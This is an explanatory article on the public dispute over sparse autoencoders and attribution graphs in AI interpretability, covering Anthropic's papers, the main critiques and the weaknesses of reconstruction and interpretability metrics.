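# The public dispute over sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs in AI interpretability

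## What sparse autoencoders are said to do, and where the claims were argued over

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, to split that activity into parts people can understand. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs. Starting in 2023, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, reported that SAEs could find such parts in language models, first in a very small one and then in a commercial product. In March 2025 it added attribution graphs, diagrams meant to trace how a model reaches a particular answer.

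Other researchers disputed much of this. Some doubted that the units an SAE finds represent what their labels suggest, and others questioned whether the method outperforms existing tools that need less compute. Google DeepMind's interpretability team publicly moved away from fundamental SAE research in March 2025, one day before Anthropic's attribution-graph papers appeared. Researchers argued mostly in public, on forums and social media as much as in papers.

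### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called activations. In the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, each activation is the output of one artificial neuron, so the obvious plan is to find out what each neuron responds to.

The plan fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Someone who sees this neuron activate learns very little about what the model is doing.

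The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied in very small networks. The hypothesis assumes that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations, meaning a particular mixture of neurons. A space with many dimensions has room for far more *nearly* perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so a network can store more concepts than it has neurons. A polysemantic neuron is then one that takes part in many mixtures. Concepts whose directions overlap slightly interfere with each other, but the interference stays low as long as only a few concepts are present at once. This is true of most text; a page of Hebrew, for example, seldom also contains DNA sequences. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated the effect in networks trained on sparse synthetic data, so for real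 language models it remained a hypothesis, though a well-motivated one.

Bricken and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by training models without superposition, but they abandoned the approach. Even when they forced models to activate very few neurons at a time, or only one, the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this using a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one context, the model predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three options in the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two contexts, the model always guesses between two options, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so the polysemantic neuron predicts better. This is why Anthropic turned to decomposing the activations of models that were already trained.

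### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. An SAE takes an activation vector *x* from the language model, turns it into a much longer list of numbers *h*, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild *x* from that list:

$$h = f\big(W_E(x - b_D) + b_E\big)$$

$$x' = W_D h + b_D$$

Here $W_E$ and $W_D$ are tables of learned weights (the encoder and the decoder), $b_E$ and $b_D$ are learned offsets, and *f* is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of *h* belongs to one unit of the SAE. Anthropic calls such a unit a "feature" in its papers. Many other researchers call it a latent and keep "feature" for a concept that the language model itself represents. This usage is clearer because people disagree about whether latents match features. Each latent has its own decoder column $d_i$, which is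 a direction in activation space, and $x'$ is a weighted sum of the directions of the active latents.

Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small, averaged over a large body of text:

$$L = \|x - x'\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i h_i \|d_i\|$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and its copy. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the latents, and the constant λ sets the balance between the two. The factor $\|d_i\|$, the length of a latent's direction, closes a loophole: without it, training could shrink every $h_i$ and lengthen every $d_i$ to match, and the penalty would vanish with nothing gained. (Bricken and colleagues fixed all the lengths at 1. The 2024 paper put the lengths into the penalty and dropped the subtraction of $b_D$ in the encoder.)

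A small example shows what the two terms do. Suppose that activations have three dimensions, that the offsets are zero, and that *x* = (1.2, 2.2, 1.0). The SAE has many latents, but on this input only two are active: one with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and strength 2, and one with direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) and strength 1. Their sum is

2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 2.2, 0.8),

which leaves a remainder of (0, 0, 0.2). With λ = 0.5 the loss is 0.04 for the error plus 1.5 for the penalty, or 1.54. A third latent with direction (0, 0, 1) and strength 0.2 would remove the remainder completely, but the penalty would rise to 1.6, so the SAE does better by leaving the remainder alone. The penalty also has a side effect. Lowering the first latent from 2 to 1.9 adds 0.01 to the error and takes 0.05 off the penalty, so training pushes active latents below their proper strength. Researchers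 call this shrinkage, and Anthropic's 2024 paper lists it among the things that significantly harm SAEs.

The training loss doesn't measure whether the latents are meaningful, so researchers have to check this afterwards. A common way to do so at scale is an automated interpretability score. A language model reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a description of the latent. A model then uses only that description to predict how strongly the latent will fire on new text, and the score measures how well the predictions match the actual activations. Steering tests a latent's effect on the output. Researchers set the latent to an artificially high or low value while the model runs and see whether the output changes as the description would suggest.

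Researchers could look for concepts in activations long before SAEs. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, such as true and false statements, to read one property from a model's activations. Probes need labels but take little compute to train, so they are a natural baseline, the simpler method that a new one must beat to show it adds something.

### The one-layer model of October 2023

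Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, about the simplest language model that nobody understood. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion of the model's activation vectors, and studied one run with 4,096 latents most closely. They mainly claimed that the latents are significantly more monosemantic than the neurons, meaning that they are closer to responding to one concept each.

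They first argued for this with a few hand-picked cases. One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Forcing the latent on made the model produce Arabic characters, and removing it hurt the model's predictions on Arabic text. The neuron whose activity best tracked this latent responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so anyone who looked only at neurons would have missed the latent.

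The main evidence about typical latents was a blind test in which one author rated latents and neurons on a scale of 0 to 14. The median latent scored 12. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a guess about it. In an automated test, Claude judged from a description which tokens a unit makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. The gap is large, though the sample was small (162 latents and neurons in all) and excluded 460 of the 4,096 latents because they never or hardly ever fired.

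Two controls test whether latents reflect the model or only the text it reads. For the first, the researchers shuffled the model's weights at random and trained an SAE on the result. Many of its latents fired on just one token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. For the second, they trained another model from a different random start and looked for each latent's closest counterpart there. The median correlation was 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons. Much of what the SAE finds therefore recurs, at least between two models with the same design and training data.

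The paper acknowledged that the researchers had no measure of success they trusted more than human judgment and were, to some extent, "wandering in the dark". When they replaced the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the layer's benefit to its predictions, a figure they said readers should take with a significant grain of salt. The paper also reported gaps in some latents. The Arabic latent did not fire on several instances of the prefix "al-", where a different latent fired instead.

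Larger SAEs broke latents into narrower ones, an effect that "Towards Monosemanticity" called feature splitting. One latent for base64 (a way of writing data as text) became three in a bigger SAE and many more in the next, and one large run had over a hundred latents that mainly responded to the word "the" in different contexts. The paper conjectured that there is an ideal set of features, which an SAE of unlimited size would find, but allowed that the "correct number of features" might not be a well-posed question. It took what it called an agnostic position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

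### Claude 3 Sonnet, May 2024

It was unclear whether a method tested on a one-layer model would work on a much larger commercial one. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that it did. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized production model. The activations came from the middle of the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

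The latents in the paper are much more abstract than those from 2023. Many respond to the same concept in several languages, and some respond to pictures of it, although the SAEs were trained only on text. One fires on bugs in Python, C and Scheme but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Forcing its activation up on correct code made the model invent an error message, and forcing it down on faulty code made the model predict the output the code would have given without the bug. Golden Gate Claude, a public demonstration that same month, used the same kind of steering. The paper also reports latents connected with deception, power-seeking, flattery and biological weapons.

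The SAEs found structure that single neurons do not show. For 82% of the latents in a random sample from the smallest SAE, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the latent above 0.3. On average, 100 random latents also got significantly higher automated interpretability scores than 100 random neurons. The paper also describes an early attempt to follow a chain of reasoning. On a prompt asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the latents that mattered most for the answer "Sacramento" represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. Templeton and colleagues call this "a somewhat cherry-picked example", and the same analysis found nothing interesting on some other prompts.

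Beside these results stands a long list of reservations:

- The reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations, with an L0 (the average number of latents active on a token) below 300. Up to about a third of the variance was therefore missing.
- In the largest SAE, 65% of the latents were dead, having never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million.
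- The authors could check that a latent's concept was present when the latent fired, but had trouble measuring the reverse, whether the latent fires whenever the concept is present.
- They had no principled yardstick. The loss stands in for interpretability, and they could not tell whether it captures what they cared about.

They also made a limited comparison between latents and linear probes. For a few concepts, they built a probe direction by subtracting the activations on negative examples from those on positive examples, using the same handful of prompts that had led them to the latent. They could not interpret the probe directions, and in most cases could not steer with them. This is a fair test of what each method offers someone who has only a few examples. It is weak evidence about probes trained on a proper labelled dataset, which is how people normally use them, and they wrote that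 it "remains to be seen" whether the advantage matters in practice. They were more confident that one compute-intensive training run yields millions of directions that anyone can then look up with little computation, and that some of these represent things nobody would have thought to build a probe for.

### Understandable latents and a complete inventory

The two papers support the modest claim that SAEs produce many latents that people can understand, and more of them than neurons would provide. Researchers also hope for something much more ambitious, called enumerative safety. If an SAE could list *all* the concepts a model uses, safety researchers could search the list for dangerous ones, such as an intention to deceive, and watch for them or establish that they are absent. Bricken and colleagues come close to this idea when they say that, without decomposing activations into independent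 parts, they see no way to "understand, search or enumerate" what a model represents. Templeton and colleagues hope to know reliably, one day, whether a model is lying.

The hope depends on much more than the modest claim does. Suppose a researcher searches an SAE for latents about deception and finds that none is active. This is reassuring only if the SAE has a latent for every relevant kind of deception, each one fires whenever it should, its label is right, and nothing important is in the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The modest claim can still hold when people cannot interpret one of the latents, but the inventory can fail if a single important concept has no latent.

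The results on completeness in "Scaling Monosemanticity" (2024) are discouraging. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London, but the paper reports finding latents for only about 60% of them in its largest SAE. Whether a concept had a latent depended closely on how often it occurs in the training text, and the paper estimates that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with around a billion live latents. The researchers suspected that they were orders of magnitude short of the full set, and that finding all of it, in all layers, would with current methods take much more computing power than training the model had taken. The paper also notes that a concept without its own latent can still show up as a combination of others: "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City. That may be enough for reading a single passage, but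 it makes searching for a concept harder, because the searcher has to know which combinations to look for.

Templeton and colleagues did not claim to have reached the ambitious goal, or even a practical use. They state that they have not shown any latents to be useful for safety, only that many plausibly are. Readers could easily take the paper to claim more. On the day of publication, Willison (2024), a software developer with a widely read weblog, wrote that Anthropic had extracted "millions of understandable features" from a production model. The SAEs did have millions of latents, but the evidence that typical ones are understandable came from comparing small random samples of them with neurons.

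### Where the argument took place

Both papers came out on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its own work without journal review. The site carries informal notes, such as *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), as well as full papers. For the 2023 paper, Anthropic invited comments from several outside researchers and printed them at the end. One of them, Neel Nanda, had trained his own SAE on a different one-layer model and confirmed that a significant fraction of the latents were interpretable. He also found that more than half of his latents almost never fired, and that nearly all of these had learned the same direction, which he could not interpret.

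The site's format made the 2023 paper easier to check than the 2024 one. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues put every latent from 90 SAEs online for readers to browse, and they had trained their model on a public dataset. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues studied Claude 3 Sonnet, a proprietary model, and they withheld its size and left the units off some plots. Outsiders could look at the latents but could not run the model or train their own SAEs on it, so critics had to test the method on models with public weights. The 2024 paper did not appear on arXiv, a server for papers that have not been peer reviewed, until May 2026. That version adds an abstract, which includes the concession that "we lack rigorous methods for evaluating whether our features faithfully capture model computations".

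The objections appeared on arXiv too, but also on X and on two connected discussion sites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. LessWrong is a general forum with many readers in AI safety, and the Alignment Forum is narrower and more technical. A researcher can post a negative result there within days of getting it, and the researchers being criticized often reply underneath. The quality varies, and a post may rest on one small experiment. Anthropic's 2024 paper still cites some of these posts, including one on LessWrong by Robert Aizi, who reported that SAEs had found only 9 of 180 expected features in a model trained on the board game Othello, and another by Wes Gurnee, whose title describes the reconstruction errors of SAEs as "(empirically) pathological".

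## Do the latents mean what their labels say?

People who set out to reproduce Anthropic's 2023 results took readable latents as the sign of success. Tom Angsten, who called himself a junior researcher, began his replication of the one-layer experiment this way. Whenever he could not make sense of a latent, he suspected his settings, a bug in his code or a weakness in the method. He later argued on the Alignment Forum that even an SAE that had found exactly the features the model uses might contain some that a person cannot read.

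His argument depends on how little stands between a latent and the output in a model with one layer. The model gives every possible next token a score (a logit) and turns the scores into probabilities. Apart from a normalization step, a latent with activation *a* simply adds *a* times a fixed number to each token's score. The odds of one token against another are then

$$\frac{P(\text{token 2})}{P(\text{token 1})} = C\,e^{a(l_2 - l_1)}$$

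where $l_1$ and $l_2$ are the fixed numbers for the two tokens and *C* collects the contributions of everything else. If nothing else changes, the odds can only rise or only fall as *a* grows.

This is not a problem for an on-off concept. For example, a latent for the HTML tag that closes a paragraph can set whatever fixed odds the next tokens should have. It can be a problem for a graded concept such as temperature, Angsten's example. Suppose writers call freezing days unpleasant, warm days pleasant and very hot days unpleasant again. The odds of "pleasant" against "unpleasant" should rise with the temperature and then fall, and no single latent can produce that pattern. The model would need at least two latents that fire together. Each would fit part of the curve, and neither would stand for anything a person would name.

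Angsten called his evidence weak. He had worked through a hypothetical case and had not found such latents in a trained model. The restriction is also tightest just before the output, so it may matter less in the middle of a deep network. If he is right, though, an unreadable latent does not prove that the SAE has failed. Later experiments also gave reasons to doubt that a readable latent proves the SAE has succeeded.

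### The strong feature hypothesis

In August 2024 Lewis Smith, who worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, published an essay on what would have to be true for a list of labelled latents to explain a model. He thought that much of the field relied on a view which few researchers would defend if someone wrote it out. He called this view the strong feature hypothesis. It combines several assumptions:

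- Networks represent some of the quantities they compute with as directions in activation space. This is the weak form of the "linear representation hypothesis", and Smith thought the evidence for it was considerable.
- Networks represent *everything* they compute with in this way, so the whole computation consists of operations on such directions. This is the strong form.
- A network can hold more of these directions than it has dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis states.
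- Each direction stands for one concept that a person can understand in isolation, without knowing the rest of the computation. Smith called this the monosemanticity assumption.

If the strong form and the monosemanticity assumption both hold, a large enough catalogue of latents completely describes the model, as enumerative safety requires. Smith complained that researchers had good evidence for the weak form but were making plans that required the strong one.

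He doubted that the world divides into simple concepts for a network to represent. If "dog" is a simple concept, for example, it is unclear whether "greyhound" is too, and whether a network should store it separately or as a variation on "dog". He also pointed out that a program can contain variables that have a clear function but no counterpart in the text. Someone who knows the program can easily understand a counter that records how often a loop has run, but would find it very hard to interpret from only a list of passages on which it is active.

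Smith's main argument against the strong form comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess player who pictures the board still has to choose a move, which is about as hard as choosing one on the real board. If every step required looking up an explicit rule, the player would need another rule for applying it, and so on without end. At some point the player must act in line with the rules through many small mechanisms, none of which represents a rule. Dennett calls such knowledge tacit. Smith's clearest case is AlphaZero, a chess program that searches through possible continuations. If it prefers one move to another because a search two hundred moves deep came out better, there may be no part of the system that represents this reason. A language model might likewise pursue a goal that no latent represents, and someone searching the labels would miss it.

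The same regress counts against monosemanticity. If a model understands a concept by activating a latent for it, we still have to explain why the latent activates for that concept. Saying that a model recognizes Arabic "with an Arabic feature" tells us something about how it stores the result, but very little about how it computes that result. The latent would have the same label whether it responded to the alphabet or to the grammar.

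This seems to refute the idea that a list of labels explains how a model works. It is weaker evidence against the modest claim about SAEs, because a label can accurately describe when a latent fires, and be useful for that reason, without explaining the mechanism.

Most replies to the essay were friendly, but some asked whether anyone could test the hypothesis. One commenter doubted that existing techniques could distinguish a model that doesn't work with directions from one that works with directions people can't interpret. Another asked what experiment could do so even in principle. Smith answered that a mechanism would count against the hypothesis if it had a clear function but nobody could describe it as operations on single directions. He cited work by Engels and colleagues on features that need more than one dimension. He conceded that a defender could always rescue the hypothesis by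 loosening the definition of a feature.

Another commenter argued that when a layer has to combine several properties and also make a decision about each, the direction perpendicular to each decision's boundary is a natural place to store that property. Smith replied that the question was empirical, and that the best reason to believe in directions was that people kept finding ones that worked. He was more pessimistic about a definitive list of features. The strong hypothesis seems to predict that SAEs will converge on one true set once they are wide enough, and he knew of no evidence for this even in toy models.

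In a later review of his own essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident, and that "is wrong" would have been better in the title than "could be wrong". He judged the regress "likely always fatal" to versions of the hypothesis that include monosemanticity. He found it more defensible to claim that directions are the model's main internal format without taking a position on whether people can interpret them, though he was sceptical of that version too.

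### How a label can go wrong

Feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues described in 2023, makes the meaning of a latent depend on the size of the SAE. In Smith's example, a model represents three colours and three shapes with six directions, and combines one of each to represent a red square or a blue circle. An SAE with nine latents can learn one for each combination. The sparsity penalty favours this because only one latent then has to be active at a time. Every label in the larger SAE is correct, but the labels no longer show that the model has a concept of red. The loss doesn't determine where the splitting should stop, and in the limit an SAE could give every input its own latent.

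Feature absorption makes a general latent fail to fire on some cases that its label covers. Suppose an SAE has a latent for U.S. cities and, because the names are so common, separate latents for New York and Los Angeles. In a passage about New York, both the general latent and the New York latent should fire. If each contributes a direction of length 1 at strength 1, the sparsity penalty is 2λ. Training can lower this penalty by adding the "U.S. city" direction to the New York latent. If the two directions are perpendicular, a single latent with a direction of length √2 gives the same reconstruction at a penalty of about 1.41λ, provided the general latent doesn't fire. Training therefore pushes the "U.S. cities" latent towards meaning "U.S. cities other than New York and Los Angeles". Someone who reads its top examples sees Boston, Denver and Chicago, and has no reason to suspect an exception.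 Chanin and colleagues described this fault in 2024. In a typical case, a latent for words that begin with L doesn't fire on "lion", which has its own latent.

Labels can also fail on weak activations, because people and language models usually write them after reading the passages on which a latent fires most strongly. The Arabic latent in Anthropic's one-layer model, for instance, was less specific to Arabic when it fired weakly. Weak activations can matter for understanding a computation. In small models, Smith found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural while the model processed relative clauses. Their strongest examples across the dataset suggested a more specific role, so a label based on those examples would have hidden what the latents did in the sentences he was studying.

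All of these faults concern a particular latent. Another problem affects the list as a whole. SAE training starts from random weights, and if an SAE discovers the features that a model really uses, the starting point should hardly matter. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that it matters a great deal. They trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed. To compare two SAEs, they gave each latent in one a unique partner in the other, choosing the pairs so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder weights led to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

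Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each, trained on one layer of the small open model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no match in the other eight. The unmatched latents scored lower for interpretability on average, but some were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of U.S. Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. The most similar latent in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.

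The overlap between seeds depends on the SAE's design and training. Paulo and Belrose obtained these figures with TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the most active latents on each token. SAEs with the older ReLU design and a sparsity penalty shared more latents, and earlier studies of GPT-2 had found over 90% overlap with smaller SAEs of that kind. Longer training also increased the overlap, while adding latents reduced it. The result therefore need not contradict Bricken and colleagues, who used ReLU SAEs and compared when latents fired instead of comparing their weights. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a universal list of features. The labels from one run may still be right, even though another run would have produced a different list.

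### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

The faults above concern how well labels fit latents. Whether a well-labelled latent reflects anything the model has learned is a separate question. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger version of Bricken and colleagues' shuffled-weights control on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

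The researchers trained SAEs on each model and on several randomized versions of it. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token as it enters the model, and randomized the rest. They also used each model as it was before training. As a control, they fed the trained model random noise in place of the embeddings, so the same token got a different vector each time it occurred and the latents had nothing consistent to respond to.

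A language model then described 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE. To score a description, the researchers marked tokens in a set of passages and asked the language model to judge, from the description alone, whether the latent fired on them. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the randomized versions overlapped with those for the trained one, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures were also often similar between the trained and randomized versions. The gap between the two was wider in the smallest model, which fits what Bricken and colleagues had seen in a one-layer model.

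The top examples for one latent from a fully randomized model all have "Stark" as the active token: the city of Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark from the Marvel films. The language model that writes the labels described the latent as "nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". A random network has no such concept, so that meaning came from the language model. But the network does receive a consistent vector for each token, and its random layers seem to preserve much of that structure, so an SAE can find latents that respond to a single word. Heap and colleagues also considered whether random networks might make their inputs more sparse, and found some support for this in toy experiments, but they left open which explanation matters more.

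The researchers also looked beyond the average score, measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, and here the trained and randomized models differed. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts, while latents in the randomized models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Only the trained model had latents that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate labels. Karvonen and colleagues had also found in 2024 that SAEs extract far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones, though chess positions are not sparse in the way text is.

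Heap and colleagues state that they do not claim SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. An earlier version of their paper was titled "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers". The current title, which the evidence supports better, attributes the problem to the metrics.

### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the SAE instead of the model. They began with synthetic data, so they knew which directions the SAEs should recover. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, to match the data.

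When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance in the data. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the TopK SAE recovered 43%. The SAEs found almost only the most common features, much as the SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet tended to miss rare concepts. When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features but still explained about two thirds of the variance. An SAE can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from directions that have little to do with the true features.

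It is less clear how far this result carries over to language models. The paper argues that a more realistic test would be harder, because real features are correlated and the synthetic ones were independent. But the synthetic task was harder in one respect, because its active features were more crowded and therefore harder to separate. It had one active feature for every five dimensions, while the main SAEs that the same authors trained on a real model had one active latent for every fourteen. The near-perfect TopK result also shows that failure was not inevitable, although TopK's advantage disappeared on real activations.

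For the real model, they used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. In the first, they fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In the second, they trained the decoder directions too, but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above. In the third, they fixed the encoder directions at random values and trained the decoder and the activation thresholds. The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents, averaged over three runs.

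| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Sparse probing here measures how accurately a classifier can detect a concept, such as the topic of a news article, from the single most informative latent, where guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact without altering others, such as changing the model's output for Paris's country to Japan while its output for the city's language stays French. On automated interpretability, the version with the nearly fixed decoder scored 0.88 and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90.

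Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, but they take the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline comes close on all of them. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained SAEs scored significantly higher in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Many of the gaps are small, though, and it is surprising that random directions get so close. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents will always contain some that happen to correlate with a given concept.

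The baseline that does best on interpretability is only partly random. Its encoder is trained, and the encoder determines when a latent fires, which is what the interpretability score measures. Its decoder can also learn a good deal, even though each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. A direction at that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction at right angles to the starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers fixed the encoder instead, so that firing patterns were random, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 on a test where guessing gives 0.5. The interpretability score therefore reflects some of what training adds. However, raising the decoder's minimum similarity to 0.95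 lowered the causal editing score only to 0.68, so the baseline's performance does not depend entirely on the generous limit of 0.8.

Both sets of experiments show that a high score on these measures does not establish that an SAE has found what a model learned, because something that could not have found it can score almost as high. They do not show that the latents of a trained SAE are arbitrary. Two SAEs can have the same average score even if one has latents for abstract ideas and the other has latents for single words. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a September 2026 survey by Shi, Li and colleagues, makes a similar distinction. An accurate description shows that people can say when a feature is active, but the network may not use that feature for anything. To show that it does, a researcher has to change the feature and measure the effect on the model's behaviour.

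Much of the defence of SAEs comes from the people who ran the tests. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and propose that new designs should have to beat the random baselines. Smith doubts the strong hypothesis, but wrote in his review that people still find SAEs valuable for exploring and debugging models. People who defend SAEs this way claim that some latents are good leads, which a researcher can check by other means before relying on them, but give up the claim that an SAE reveals the model's true variables.

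### Why an average score can mislead

Researchers usually report interpretability by scoring a random sample of latents and averaging the scores. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents per SAE, and Korznikov and colleagues sampled 200. A further weakness of this method, for trained and random SAEs alike, is that the sample is as likely to include a latent that fires on one token in a million as one that fires on half of all tokens.

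An invented example shows what this can hide. Suppose that an SAE has 10,000 latents. Of these, 9,990 each respond to one particular pair of words, such as "prime minister" or "post office", and their labels score 0.95. The other ten each fire on half of all tokens in no pattern that anyone can discern, and score 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The average over latents is

$$\frac{9990 \times 0.95 + 10 \times 0.50}{10000} \approx 0.95,$$

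so the SAE looks almost perfectly interpretable. Now take a typical token, and suppose that one word-pair latent is active on it along with five of the ten dense ones. Five of the six active latents are unreadable. If each latent counts in proportion to how often it fires, the average becomes

$$\frac{1 \times 0.95 + 5 \times 0.50}{6} \approx 0.58.$$

The lower figure is the relevant one for understanding what the model is doing on a given passage. The dense latents could be carrying most of the information, while the word-pair latents record little beyond what a reader can already see in the text. Adding more word-pair latents could even raise such an SAE's unweighted average without making the model easier to understand.

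Weighting by frequency corrects this, but a latent for deception that fires on one token in a million would then barely affect the score. A safety researcher might care more about that latent's label than about all the others.

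## What the reconstruction leaves out

Interpretability scores apply only to an SAE's latents, not to the part of each activation that the latents don't reconstruct. In Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, that part was up to about a third of the variance. If a concept is in that part, it has no label, and someone searching the latents won't find it.

A sparsity penalty or a fixed limit allows an SAE only a few active latents for each activation, so its reconstruction always loses part of that activation. Allowing fewer active latents generally increases the error, while giving the SAE more latents to choose from reduces it.

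### Two measures of the loss

The simpler measure compares the activation *x* with its copy *x′*:

$$\text{normalized error} = \frac{\text{mean of } \|x - x'\|^2}{\text{mean of } \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. The score is the fraction of the variance that the SAE leaves unexplained, so 0 means a perfect copy and 1 means the SAE does no better than always producing the average.

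For the other measure, researchers replace the original with the copy inside the language model, let the model finish its computation, and record how much worse it predicts the next token. They usually score the predictions by cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

The two measures can disagree because some directions in a model's activations affect its output more than others. Suppose that 99% of the variance lies along a direction that hardly affects the output, and 1% lies along a direction that encodes whether the subject of the sentence is plural. An SAE that captures only the first direction has a normalized error of 0.01. But when its reconstruction replaces the original activations, the model gives "is" and "are" equal probability wherever the next word must be one of them. If it previously gave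 the correct verb a probability near 1, its loss on those tokens rises from nearly 0 to ln 2, or about 0.69.

*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), an online research log, compares SAEs on the middle layers of models of different sizes, with the number of active latents held fixed. In larger models, the SAEs explained a larger share of the variance, but replacing the activations with their reconstructions preserved the model's behaviour less well. The log attributes the better scores to the way activation variance changes with scale and does not treat the result as evidence of a hard limit on interpretability.

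A rise in loss is also hard to judge without something to compare it with. Many papers compare it with the damage from setting the activation to zero. Suppose that the intact model has a loss of 2.0, the model with zeroed activations has a loss of 12.0, and the model with the SAE's copy has a loss of 2.2. The SAE has then recovered

$$\frac{12.0 - 2.2}{12.0 - 2.0} = 98\%$$

of the loss, which sounds excellent. Now suppose that during training the loss falls in proportion to $C^{-0.05}$, where *C* is the amount of computation. A model with a loss of 2.2 would have needed only

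$$\left(\frac{2.0}{2.2}\right)^{1/0.05} \approx 0.15$$

of the original computation. By this reckoning the SAE has undone 85% of the training.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, June 2024) reports a real figure of this kind for an SAE with 16 million latents, trained on GPT-4 at a layer five sixths of the way through the model. The SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss by the zeroing measure, but when its reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Only 7% of the latents were dead, so dead latents do not account for the gap. The paper gives the 98.2% in a footnote, because zeroing does so much damage that "even very poorly explaining the behavior can result in high scores".

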